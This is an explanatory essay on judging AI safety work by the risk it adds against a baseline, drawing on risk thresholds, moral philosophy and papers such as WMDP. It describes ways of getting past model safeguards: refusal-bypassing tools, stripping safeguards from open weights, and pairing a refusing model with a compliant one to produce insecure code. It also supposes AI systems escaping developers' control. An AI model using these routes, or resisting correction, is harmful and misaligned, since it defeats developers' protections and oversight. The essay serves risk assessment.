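# Relative and absolute baselines for judging whether AI safety work adds risk

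## What do added risk and total risk mean, and what can serve as the baseline?

AI safety work sometimes creates risk. Researchers who test whether a model can help someone build a weapon have to write down what such help would look like, and anyone can use a tool that finds a model's weak spots. A reviewer can judge such work by how much risk it adds to what would exist anyway, which researchers call marginal risk or added risk. Alternatively, the reviewer can check the absolute risk, which is the total from all sources, against a fixed limit.

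In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons so that anyone could measure how much hazardous knowledge a language model holds. Someone reviewing the plan for added risk would ask what an attacker could learn from the questions that a search engine would not already turn up. If the reviewer were judging total risk instead, they would ask whether the danger of a biological attack, with these questions in circulation, is acceptable, without using the search engine as a comparison.

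Li and colleagues mostly answered the first reviewer. They chose areas of biology whose disclosure was "unlikely to cause significant additional risk", and defended some of the more sensitive ones by arguing that a low-skilled person could find most of the material online. Subject experts also flagged sensitive questions, two further experts checked every question in biology and chemistry, and outside lawyers helped assess the set against US export controls. The team removed 122 biology questions and kept them as a private test. Each expert worked from a personal view of the risk, so it is hard to know whether the team removed a given question because it added something new or because the subject was too dangerous regardless of what was already public.

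*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) also withholds material, in this case models' answers to the test prompts, because some could enable harm. Its prompts leave out specialist terms too, which makes the test somewhat less effective.

### Risk, and the difference between two risks

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, use "risk" in the ordinary engineering sense, as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk over time, turns this into a single number, the expected harm over a set period:

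R = Σ p(ω) · h(ω)

Here ω ranges over the possible outcomes, p(ω) is the probability of each outcome within the period, and h(ω) is the harm it would do. A one-in-a-thousand chance per year of an attack that kills 5,000 people comes to five expected deaths a year. Regulators seldom rely on that average alone. Koessler and colleagues found that limits on fatalities usually pair several levels of harm with several likelihoods, and often treat an accident that kills one person separately from one that kills many.

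R belongs to a situation and not to a model alone, since it moves with who has access, what safeguards exist and how well society can defend itself. Absolute risk is R for the whole situation. Marginal risk is what remains after a subtraction:

marginal risk = R(with the action) − R(under the baseline)

Added risk is the risk with the action minus the risk at the baseline, which is the situation with which a reviewer compares the action. It can be negative, as people hope it will be for safety work. Li and colleagues used their questions to develop a method for removing hazardous knowledge from models, and it cut one small model's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. If developers apply such methods to models that people would otherwise misuse, publishing the questions may lower risk on balance. A fair estimate of added risk has to include any misuse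 prevented this way.

Marginal risk is the difference between two risks, not their ratio, and the distinction matters. Take an event that would kill a million people. If its probability rises from 1 in a million to 2 in a million, the risk doubles, but the increase is only one expected death. If the probability rises from 10% to 11%, the risk grows by only a tenth, but the increase is 10,000 expected deaths. Similarly, Koessler and colleagues note that sharks kill so few people that a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks would hardly show, while a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be a disaster. They therefore want increases stated "in absolute, not relative, terms". This wording can be confusing, because an increase stated in percentage points or deaths is still marginal risk, while "absolute risk" refers only to the total.

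### What can serve as the baseline

The formula leaves the baseline open, and a reviewer has at least five candidates.

- **Human performance.** Evaluators give people and a model the same task and compare the scores. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, argue that such comparisons mean little unless evaluators run the human side carefully and report how they did it.
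- **The world at an earlier date.** Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk before safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a 2025 survey by an industry body of large AI developers.
- **The developer's own previous model.** Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, give the example of the UK's AI Security Institute, which compared an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the earlier version.
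- **A competitor's model.** The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, its published policy for managing severe risks, lets the company adjust its safeguards under certain conditions if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones.
- **The projected future without the action.** A team might argue that someone else will publish the same thing within a year. Koessler and colleagues see a danger in this: each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

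In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Chen and Alaga sort baselines by whether they include modern AI. A pre-AI baseline excludes it, for instance by allowing only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the already available models that enable the most risk. They found that developers don't consistently specify which baseline they mean.

An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. A developer asks people without laboratory training to plan a harmful biological procedure with the help of its new model, and 30% of them produce a plan that experts judge workable. The developer's rule is that a release may raise the success rate by no more than 5 percentage points.

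| Baseline | Success rate under the baseline | Difference made by the new model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained biologists without AI | 60% | −30 points | passes |
| Novices with the tools of 2023 | 10% | +20 points | fails |
| Novices with the developer's previous model | 22% | +8 points | fails |
| Novices with a competitor's model | 28% | +2 points | passes |
| Novices with the models expected in a year | 35% | −5 points | passes |

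The model is the same in every row, so a developer that picks its baseline after seeing the results can usually find a row in which the model passes. The first row is perhaps the most misleading, since few people are trained biologists and the worry is about everyone else. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that studies of biological and cyber misuse typically compare a model with internet search. It says that comparing a model with other language models can help with release decisions, but warns against relying on that comparison alone, because total risk could then grow very fast.

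If the baseline is fixed, a limit on added risk is close to a limit on total risk. Suppose R₀ is the risk under the baseline and R is the risk counting everyone's contribution. Requiring R − R₀ to be at most c is then the same as requiring R to be at most R₀ + c, which limits the total. The standard in the 2023 row of the table is weaker because it compares one model with the old tools and leaves out any risk that other models have added since.

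### Thresholds, and why the total is hard to estimate

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability or the expected amount of harm. Older industries have them. Koessler and colleagues cite US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. A threshold can also limit marginal risk instead of total risk. One example for AI from Koessler and colleagues is a cap on how many percentage points a system may add to the likelihood of a damaging cyberattack.

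AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards before going further, such as Meta's example of "PhD level proficiency in biology". Ability is easier to test than risk, so companies use it as a loose proxy. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) object in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that capability thresholds mainly capture whether a harm is possible and often neglect context, including who might want to cause it. Koessler and colleagues recommend that, while risk estimates remain unreliable, companies set risk thresholds first, use them to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

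The estimates are unreliable partly because catastrophes involving AI are rare or have never happened. Nuclear engineers can often use records of how frequently components fail, but AI analysts have to rely on models and expert judgment. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their systems can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about who might misuse them.

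Marginal risk avoids part of this difficulty. Suppose N people a year attempt some attack, each succeeds with probability p, each success does harm H, and all other sources together contribute B. The total is B + N·p·H. If a new model raises p from p₀ to p₁ and leaves everything else alone, the marginal risk is

N · H · (p₁ − p₀)

B has dropped out, so nobody needs to estimate it. A trial can measure something close to p₁ − p₀ by giving one group the model and another group only ordinary tools. Researchers call this gain in performance uplift. N and H remain, so a trial that finds an uplift of 20 percentage points has not yet measured a risk. The release may also raise N, because some people may try who otherwise never would have. Dividing p₁ by p₀ would remove N and H as well, but it brings back the problem from the example of sharks and heart attacks.

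The same advantage appears in more ordinary uses of AI. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) considers organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. Often nobody can say how many of the old process's decisions were right, because the outcomes arrive late or never. The paper therefore proposes assessing the difference between the old process and the AI system instead.

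For some dangers, subtracting a baseline does not make the risk easier to estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which analysts first estimate the risk without language models, from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert advice, and then estimate how much risk the models add. The procedure applies differently to scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because there is no earlier rate to start from. If the risk without advanced AI is zero, the risk that all AI systems together add is the total risk.

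### From model releases to safety work

The term "marginal risk" became common in a debate about open weights. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and a developer that publishes them lets anyone run and modify the model. The developer cannot take them back, and by default cannot see what people do with them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that critics of such releases were often measuring the wrong thing. An open model might give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information was on the internet. The paper proposed assessing how much open models raise the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or existing technology such as web search, and it also allowed hypothetical baselines. By August 2026, marginal risk was a central concept in many analyses, according to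 *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

Safety researchers now face the same comparison in their own work, and four kinds of that work matter most here. Evaluations, such as the WMDP questions, test what a model can do or tends to do, including dangerous things. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose, for example by looking for prompts that get past its refusals, so that the developer can fix the gap before someone hostile finds it. Interpretability researchers study how a model's internals produce its behaviour, and a good account of how a model refuses a request may also help someone switch the refusal off. The fourth kind is the open release of tools and weights for other safety researchers. Kapoor and colleagues point out that several forms of interpretability, security and safety research need access to weights, so the same release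 can both contribute to safety and enable misuse.

The worry that safety work could add risk predates the terminology of the open-weights debate. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warned that people who test for dangerous capabilities could end up spreading them. Published results might encourage a government to start a weapons programme, and a criminal might be able to use the techniques that bring out a hidden ability in one model on a similar one. The paper also distinguished evaluators who fine-tune an existing model from those whose work to produce a dangerous capability would count as a research contribution in its own right. This distinction is effectively a judgment about marginal risk, and the baseline is what other people already know how to do.

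## When is it right to count only the risk an action adds?

Suppose a safety team has built a tool that finds prompts that get past a model's refusals, and has to decide whether to publish it. If the team doesn't publish, people using other methods will do about 100 units of harm next year. If it does, attackers with the new tool will do 2 units more, and developers who use it to repair their models will prevent 5, so the total will be 97. If the other methods did 10,000 units of harm instead, publishing would still reduce the total by 3, to 9,997.

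The case for counting only marginal risk is that harm that will happen under every available option, however terrible, gives no reason to prefer one option to another. Suppose publishing a tool would reduce total harm from 100 units to 97. A team that refused to publish anything while total harm was above 50 would keep the tool private, and the world would suffer the extra 3 units.

Background risk can still affect how much harm an action adds. If engineers can repair two damaged power stations at once but not three, a third attack does far more damage than the first. A reviewer then has to know about the other attacks to work out how much harm the third adds, but should still base the decision on that added harm.

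### The argument from decision theory

*The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, a philosophy paper by Gallow, illustrates the idea with a bet on whether the world ends tonight. If it ends, no money changes hands, and taking the bet has no effect on whether it ends. Someone deciding whether to bet can therefore ignore that possibility and ask only whether the bet is good if the world survives. More generally, when a choice neither causes nor prevents an event, and two options lead to the same outcome if the event doesn't happen, only their outcomes if it does happen should decide between them.

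Suppose the team is 95% sure that attackers already have something as good as its tool, and suppose publishing would do neither harm nor good if they do. The team can then ignore that case and decide as if attackers had no equivalent. If publishing would be unwise under that assumption, the team shouldn't publish. The high chance that attackers already have an equivalent makes the expected harm smaller, but it isn't a reason to publish. The team needs a benefit to justify publishing, such as helping developers who don't yet have a tool like this.

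Counting only the difference an action makes can also be strict. In one of Derek Parfit's thought experiments, retold in Philosophy Now, a hundred people will die unless four rescuers all join a mission, but one of the four could save fifty other people alone. Splitting the credit equally gives each rescuer 25 lives, so leaving looks better. But all hundred die if that rescuer leaves, so joining saves 100 lives and leaving saves 50. Likewise, if attackers have three of the four things they need and a safety paper supplies the last one, the paper's marginal risk is the whole expected harm of the attack, not a quarter of it.

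MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, compares what happens when a person takes a job with what would have happened if someone else had taken it. A charity worker who saves ten lives a week, and whose replacement would have saved nine, makes a difference of one life a week. An engineer who joins a petrochemical company makes other people worse off only if more carbon dioxide enters the air than if the next applicant had taken the job.

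Many people resist this reasoning when the act itself is ugly. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen discusses politicians who defend selling weapons to oppressive governments on the ground that another country would have sold them anyway. He cites a case from the philosopher Victor Tadros in which a soldier is about to kill a villager and a bystander does it instead, in exchange for some jellybeans. The villager is no worse off, yet Tadros thinks the bystander surely acts wrongly. Christensen suggests that arms sellers who argue this way treat other people's vulnerability as an opportunity for gain. He may well be right, and if so, an act can be wrong without adding risk. But his objection is to how the sellers treat the victims, and measuring total risk wouldn't capture that either.

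It also matters who is choosing. Parfit (1988) points out in *What We Together Do* that when one person asks "what should I do?", the actions of others are part of the circumstances, but when a group asks "what should we do?", its members' actions are not. A lone research team can usually treat other developers' releases as part of the background, but a government that could regulate all those developers can't. This difference matters a great deal when a harm is overdetermined, meaning that several actors each do enough to cause it.

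### When "it is already available" is a good argument

People who appeal to marginal risk usually argue that attackers can already get something similar. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) accepts that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely repeats what is already cheap and accessible. The word "accessible" is important, as an invented example shows.

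Take 1,000 would-be attackers. An existing tool raises an attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, but only 40% of them can use it, because the rest haven't heard of it or can't get it to run. The expected number of successes is

400 × 1% + 600 × 0.1% = 4.6

Someone then releases a second tool, exactly as capable but better known, and now 90% of the attackers can use one or the other:

900 × 1% + 100 × 0.1% = 9.1

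With no tool, the expected number of successes would have been 1. The first tool added 3.6 and the second added another 4.5, nearly doubling the total, even though a test would find no difference in capability between the two tools.

In their brief, Williams and colleagues set out three conditions under which misuse risk would stay the same if a developer lowered its safeguards to match those of an equally capable competitor. Attackers must know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using both models. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold, based on their own judgment rather than measured frequencies.

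Attackers may not know about the alternative because nobody has publicised what it can do, or they may pick a famous model over a more dangerous obscure one. Switching is probably easy in most cases, according to Williams and colleagues, but moving from a hosted model to an open one can take computing power and technical skill that an attacker lacks. These barriers can disappear quickly. Tse and colleagues note that a professional team can strip the safeguards from an open model and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download.

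A comparison should therefore use what attackers can get. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, researchers fine-tuned it to be as harmful as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the fine-tuned model was on average less capable than OpenAI's o3, and that the release might add some new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. The comparison with o3 is useful for judging capability but less useful for judging added risk, because o3 was a hosted model with safeguards, and attackers couldn't download a version without them.

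Christensen's questions for arms sellers also apply here. The seller has to know how much other suppliers can deliver, when, at what price, and whether they might later refuse, not only that they exist. Christensen adds that buyers normally choose a supplier for some advantage, such as quality or price, so the starting presumption should be that the sale makes a difference. Similarly, if attackers would switch to a new tool while the old one is still free to use, the new one presumably offers them some advantage.

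### Combinations of models

Attackers can also gain by combining two models, even if neither is dangerous alone. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, paired strong models that refuse harmful requests with weaker open models that usually comply but often lack the skill. They used the strong model for the hard but harmless parts of a task and the weak model for the easy but harmful parts. When the task was to write working code with a deliberate security flaw, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone.

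The researchers also split the task the same way but gave every part to a single model. This rarely helped, so the gain came from combining models, not from dividing the work. The gain varied a lot between pairs. Mixtral 8x7B, another open model, succeeded 25% of the time alone and only 31% with Claude 3 Opus. The questions were synthetic and GPT-4 graded the answers, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the finding that some of the gains were very large.

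A developer that tested Claude 3 Opus alone would have concluded that it added nothing to this danger, since it succeeded 0% of the time. But when either Claude 3 Opus or Llama 2 70B was already available, adding the other raised the success rate by about 40 percentage points. Summing the two increases would count the same danger twice, because each measures the effect of adding the second model to the first.

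These models are old, but later work suggests the same thing. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) showed that even strongly safeguarded models can help attackers make open models more dangerous. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) reported a scan of 211,575 pairs of add-ons for AI agents from an online registry, where each add-on was safe on its own. The scanner flagged 22% of the pairs. After people checked a sample with help from language models, the estimate fell to about 4%, or roughly 8,600 pairs.

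A new add-on joins a whole registry, so it can have many risky partners even if only four percent of pairs are risky. The number of pairs scanned is exactly what 651 add-ons would form, which implies that each has about 26 risky partners on average. This estimate covers add-ons, not models, and depends on the ten dangerous patterns that the scanner looked for. Still, it suggests that the condition "gains nothing by combining" is hard to meet once many tools are in circulation.

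### Whether the alternative is independent, and how long it lasts

"Someone else will publish it anyway" is a good argument only if the other person's decision doesn't depend on yours. Suppose that publishing a technique raises the chance that a rival publishes a more dangerous version from 50% to 80%. Then the marginal risk of the first publication includes 30% of the harm expected if the rival publishes. A team that treats the rival's decision as fixed will leave this out.

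Decision theorists disagree about whether to weigh what a choice is evidence for, or only what it causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes two players who can't communicate but know that they think exactly alike. If one cooperates, that is good evidence that the other will too, but it doesn't cause the other to do so. Causal decision theory counts only what a choice causes, so it recommends not cooperating. Two AI laboratories with similar staff and incentives may be a little like these players, since each decides to publish because the other probably will, and each one's reasoning is evidence about the other's. Most real cases don't require settling this dispute, because laboratories read each other's announcements and so influence each other causally.

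The alternative also has to last, especially if the release is permanent, as it is with open weights. Suppose an open model only lets attackers do what they can already do through a gap in a hosted model's safeguards. If the host fixes the gap after two months, the open model adds no risk until then but may add a good deal afterwards.

The opposite case, in which the alternative doesn't exist yet, is a matter of timing. Return to the second tool in the example, which added 4.5 successes, and suppose that a fresh 1,000 attackers try every year. If someone else would release an equivalent in six months, releasing the tool today adds half a year of exposure, or about 2.25 successes. But nobody knows the date for certain. If there is an 80% chance of an equivalent in six months and a 20% chance that none will appear for five years, the expected extra exposure is

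0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.4 years

which comes to 6.3 successes, nearly three times as many. A small chance of a long wait can easily dominate the calculation.

Six months may also matter more than its length suggests. If defenders would have used that time to fix the weakness, the later release would have done little damage, so the early one adds nearly all of the harm. But early publication sometimes gets defenders working on a problem they would otherwise have ignored, so a team has to consider what both attackers and defenders would do with the time.

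### Comparing with a safer way of doing the same thing

People often measure added risk against a world in which nobody acts. That is the wrong comparison if the team could have done the same work more safely. In the example at the start, publishing the tool reduced harm by 3 units compared with withholding it. Suppose the team could instead share it privately with developers, which would add only 0.2 units of misuse and prevent 4.5, reducing harm by 4.3. Full publication is better than withholding the tool, but it results in 1.3 units more harm than private sharing, and the team should judge publication by that difference.

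Tse and colleagues similarly think that the question for open-weight models is often which release channel to use "rather than whether to release at all". Their example is GLM-5.3, from Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote the framework. Citing the model's potential for misuse, Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Li and colleagues did something similar on a smaller scale by withholding some of their questions.

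Sharing a tool with only a few developers can be right even when some other choice is certain to turn out better. Parfit describes miners trapped in one of two flooding shafts, each equally likely. Closing one floodgate saves ten if they are in the first shaft and nobody if they are in the second, and closing another does the reverse. Closing a third saves nine wherever they are, and is clearly right even though one of the others would have saved ten. A team that doesn't know whether attackers have an equivalent tool may be in the same position. Publishing the tool in full might be best if they do and keeping it secret best if they don't, while sharing it with a few developers does fairly well either way.

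A comparison with an existing practice also assumes that the practice is acceptable. Chen and colleagues state this assumption openly. In their case study, an organisation has two people score each application and wants to replace one of them with a language model. Chen and colleagues' method assumes that the risk from human scoring is tolerable and looks for differences from it. If that risk is not tolerable, finding no added risk only means that the new process is about as bad as the old one.

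### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

The conditions sometimes hold for deliberate misuse. They are most likely to hold when the new item closely duplicates something free, permanent and widely known among attackers, such as a fact in every textbook. They are much less likely to hold for a tool that makes scattered information convenient to use, because more people can then act on it. If 95% of the attackers in the earlier example could already use the first tool, a second tool of equal capability could add at most 0.45 successes, provided that it attracted no new attackers and gave no extra advantage when combined with the first.

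Accidents rarely meet the conditions, since the harm tends to grow with the number of people exposed. Williams and colleagues give the examples of models that offer bad health advice or worsen someone's mental illness. One company's unsafe model does not protect the users of another's. Suppose a model seriously harms one user in 100,000, and an equally unsafe competitor attracts 5 million people. If all of them are new to such models, the competitor adds 50 serious harms. If 4 million switched from the first model, it adds only 10. So availability elsewhere reduces the added risk of accidents only to the extent that people switch from something at least as unsafe.

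The same distinction applies to laboratories. Williams and colleagues mention that when several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the added risk from one more to be fairly low. That is reasonable if the fear is that knowledge will spread, but much less so if the fear is a leak, because each new laboratory adds its own chance of one.

The conditions are least likely to hold for loss of control, where an AI system escapes its developers' ability to correct or stop it. If one model carries a 1% chance of such an event and a second, independent model carries another 1%, the chance of at least one event is

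1 − 0.99² = 1.99%

so the second model has almost doubled the risk. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might interact, for instance by exchanging code, and become harder to control than any one of them. The second model would add less if both could fail only in the same circumstances, but a developer would need evidence of that, and similar test scores wouldn't provide it.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse than proprietary release does. They are comparing two ways of releasing the same model, so their reasoning doesn't imply that another model adds no risk, and a developer can't use it to argue that a competitor's dangerous system makes its own harmless.

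## Why can each actor's added risk be small when the total is unacceptable?

Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such system determines the outcome. It has a 90% chance of killing everyone and a 10% chance of being safe and stopping any later system from doing harm. With one developer, the risk is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. With two it is 86.4%, and with three it is 89.28%, so the third adds only 2.88 percentage points.

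These numbers are invented and pessimistic, but they show how an overdetermined harm works. The third developer adds less than a thirtieth of the total risk, even though there are only three developers. It makes a difference only if both of the others fail to build anything, and the chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. It therefore adds 4% of the 72% risk it would create alone, which is 2.88 percentage points.

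More generally, suppose there are n developers, each builds a dangerous system with probability p, and the first system is catastrophic with probability q. Then

total risk = q · [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

risk added by the last developer = q · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The last developer's added risk is the risk it would pose alone, q · p, multiplied by the chance that nobody else builds.

Now suppose each developer instead has a 1% chance of a serious accident. The same formula, with p at 1% and q at 100%, gives very different results.

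| Developers | Total risk of catastrophe | Added by the last | Total risk of an accident | Added by the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points | 1% | 1 point |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points | 1.99% | 0.99 points |
| 3 | 89.28% | 2.88 points | 2.97% | 0.98 points |

The third developer adds nearly all of its own accident risk to the chance of at least one accident, because there is a 98% chance that the other two have none. If the number of accidents matters, the third developer adds all of its risk, since the expected number rises from 0.02 to 0.03.

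Risk from other actors makes one's own contribution smaller only if the harms are redundant, meaning that a second would do no damage the first had not already done. Human extinction is redundant in this sense because it can happen only once, whereas leaks at two laboratories can each do separate damage. Uncomfortably, for redundant harms, the argument that "the others are just as dangerous" gets stronger as the others become more dangerous.

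Both calculations assume that the developers' risks are independent, which is doubtful when they all use similar technology. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a shared method has a flaw that makes every system fail. The chance of at least one accident is then 1% whether there is one developer or three, so the third adds no risk. Competition can instead increase the risk the third developer adds. If its arrival makes everyone hurry, and the chance that the first system is catastrophic rises from 90% to 95%, the total becomes 94.24% and the third developer has added 7.84 percentage points.

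People who defend joining such a race often make the stronger claim that their own added risk is negative. In the example, if all three developers are equally likely to finish first, the third needs only a better than 19% chance of its system being safe to lower the total by joining, compared with 10% for the others. At 30%, the total falls from 86.4% to about 82.7%. But all three developers can believe that their own joining lowers the total. If they are all wrong and each system has a 10% chance of being safe, they all join and the risk is 89.28%.

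### A limit that everyone passes

Suppose a regulator lets each of three developers add up to 3 points of risk, given what the others are doing. Each adds 2.88 points, so all three pass without taking smaller steps to get under the limit. Their added risks sum to 8.64 points, but the total risk is 89.28 points, so the remaining 80.64 points don't appear in anyone's assessment.

Developers can eliminate those points by stopping together. The risk falls by 2.88 points if one withdraws, 17.28 if two do, and the full 89.28 if all three do. Assessing each withdrawal separately would miss most of the benefit of an agreement.

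The problem gets worse with more developers. If there are ten, the total risk is just under 90%, and the tenth adds about 1 chance in 2.7 million. For any one person, that is below the 1 in a million annual chance of death that Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, treats as broadly acceptable. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, warns against ignoring such chances when very many people are exposed or when many others take the same chance. In his example, each of the many components in a nuclear reactor has a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing catastrophically, and engineers who ignored such chances would soon have a disaster. Among 8 billion people, the tenth developer's added risk still means about 2,900 expected deaths. That is a good reason not to be the tenth developer, but it doesn't adequately measure what is wrong with a total risk of nearly 90%.

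*When Is Inefficacy Objectionable*, a philosophy post from 2020, argues that a theory may excuse one person if everyone else is certain to bring about a harm whatever that person does, because the fault lies with the others. A theory is objectionable if everyone follows it successfully and they still bring about the harm together. The regulator's 3-point limit fails in this way, since all three developers obey it and the risk is 89.28%. But a lone developer who can't influence the others would be right to think that its own withdrawal would lower the risk by only 2.88 points.

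### Dividing the total between the developers

There is another way of keeping accounts, which leaves no risk unassigned. The Shapley value, named after the mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley, is the average of what each participant adds over all the orders in which they could have arrived. Each developer comes first in a third of the orders and adds 72 points, second in a third and adds 14.4, and last in a third and adds 2.88:

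(72 + 14.4 + 2.88) / 3 = 29.76

Each developer therefore gets 29.76 points, and the three shares add up to the total. In the accident case, each gets 0.99 points, which is close to the risk it adds.

In this example, if the developers are equally likely to finish first, the Shapley value of 29.76% is also the chance that a particular developer's system is the one that kills everyone. That makes it a reasonable basis for sharing responsibility, for instance when deciding how much each developer should pay towards safety research or inspections, even though each could truthfully point to the risk from the other two.

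The Shapley value does not measure how the risk would change if one developer chose differently. If a developer withdraws, the risk falls by 2.88 points, not by its Shapley share of 29.76, because someone else would probably have built the system instead. A variant of Parfit's case of the four rescuers shows the danger of confusing the two. The four can save the hundred without help, and a fifth person can either join them or save ten others elsewhere. Joining looks better if each rescuer is credited with a fifth of the hundred, or twenty lives, but then ten people die needlessly. The fifth person's Shapley value is also twenty, so using it to decide what to do leads to the same mistake. Similarly, a developer that could either withdraw or spend its resources on defences that cut the total risk by 10 points should choose the defences, even though its Shapley share is nearly 30.

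Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, objects to assigning each person a share of a group's results, because the share doesn't show whether that person's own act had any effect. In his unfinished 1988 draft, Parfit accepts shares only where an act's average effect equals its marginal effect. For the three developers, the average is about ten times the marginal effect. Parfit also doubts that blame is a fixed quantity to be divided, since two murderers who act together don't each deserve half the blame a lone murderer would. Shapley values may therefore be better suited to splitting costs than to assigning blame.

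### Can an unnecessary contribution be wrong?

Philosophers have argued about such cases for decades, mostly using examples of weapons, voting and pollution. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Glover, 1975), a scientist is offered a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but correctly says that someone else will otherwise take the job.

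Glover separates harms that come in degrees from harms that are all or nothing. His example of the first kind is a village where a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes a single bean from each of the hundred plates. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the noticeable harm, rather than none of it. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

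Glover applies this principle only where harm comes in degrees, so it doesn't justify holding each developer responsible for a third of the catastrophe. Human extinction is more like an election, in which one side wins outright. Side effects aside, someone who knew exactly how everyone else would vote would have no reason to vote unless their vote could produce a tie or a win. On this reasoning, the third developer's contribution depends on the 4% chance that the others fail.

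Glover notes that an act can seem trivial beside a large problem when the same act would seem very important in another setting. An extra 2.88 percentage points looks small next to 86.4%, but it is a 2.88% chance of killing 8 billion people, or about 230 million expected deaths. A developer that took its marginal risk seriously would need an extraordinary benefit to justify going ahead. The argument from redundancy is a real excuse only when there are more developers or the others are nearly certain to succeed.

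Parfit (1984) gives a case in which the harm is certain. X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Given what the other did, neither made the victim worse off. Anyone who looks only at the effects of each act must conclude that neither gunman acted wrongly, which Parfit considers absurd. He proposed that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. On his account, the people responsible are the smallest group who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

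For three developers who would each build regardless, this gives a sensible answer. All three belong to the group, because removing one or two of them leaves a risk of at least 72%. But developers usually react to each other. If the third would stop once the first two did, the smallest group is the first two, and the third is not in it. If each of the three would stop once the other two did, any two of them form such a group, so there is no single smallest one. Parfit recognised that his definition needed a further claim for cases like this.

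By 1988 Parfit had changed his mind about this approach. In the draft, he explains that the mistake was his own and that the effects of single acts are enough. If neither gunman knew about the other, each had reason to believe that he would be killing someone, so each acted wrongly. If they agreed in advance to shoot, each made it more likely that the other would, and that was wrong because of its own effects. Likewise, an AI company whose early entry encouraged others to join can't later treat their presence as something it had no part in causing.

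Philosophers continued to dispute Parfit's earlier view. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Frank Jackson held that consequentialists may look only at single acts. Ben Eggleston defended Parfit's earlier position but thought it implied that mere participation can matter morally.

### Small chances of making all the difference

Kagan also considers acts one at a time, and tries to show that they matter more often than people think. Suppose a shop orders a new crate of 25 chickens whenever it has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on the number of chickens that farms raise. But a customer who doesn't know how many others will buy has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is that farms raise one more.

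He adds that a customer makes a difference only if the shop would have ordered fewer chickens without them. If the shop sells 67 chickens in a day, it orders two crates, and it would still have ordered two if any one customer had stayed at home, including the one who took the 25th or 50th chicken. Similarly, each developer's added risk depends on the 4% chance that nobody else would have built a dangerous system, not on its roughly 33% chance of finishing first, so Kagan's method gives 2.88 points.

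His reply works well for the chickens because the order gets larger as the chance of affecting it gets smaller. If crates held 100 chickens, each purchase would have a 1 in 100 chance of changing the order, and the expected effect would still be one chicken. Adding developers also lowers each one's chance of making a difference, but the catastrophe stays the same size. So the method that shows why an ordinary shopper should care gives the tenth developer only a tiny share of the blame for a 90% risk.

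The shopper's case is disputed. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues against the appeal by Kagan and others to expected consequences. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) explains that one of his arguments is that a person might learn about buffers in a supply chain and so become confident that one purchase is far from any threshold. The developers have an obvious buffer of this kind, since two rivals are each 80% likely to succeed.

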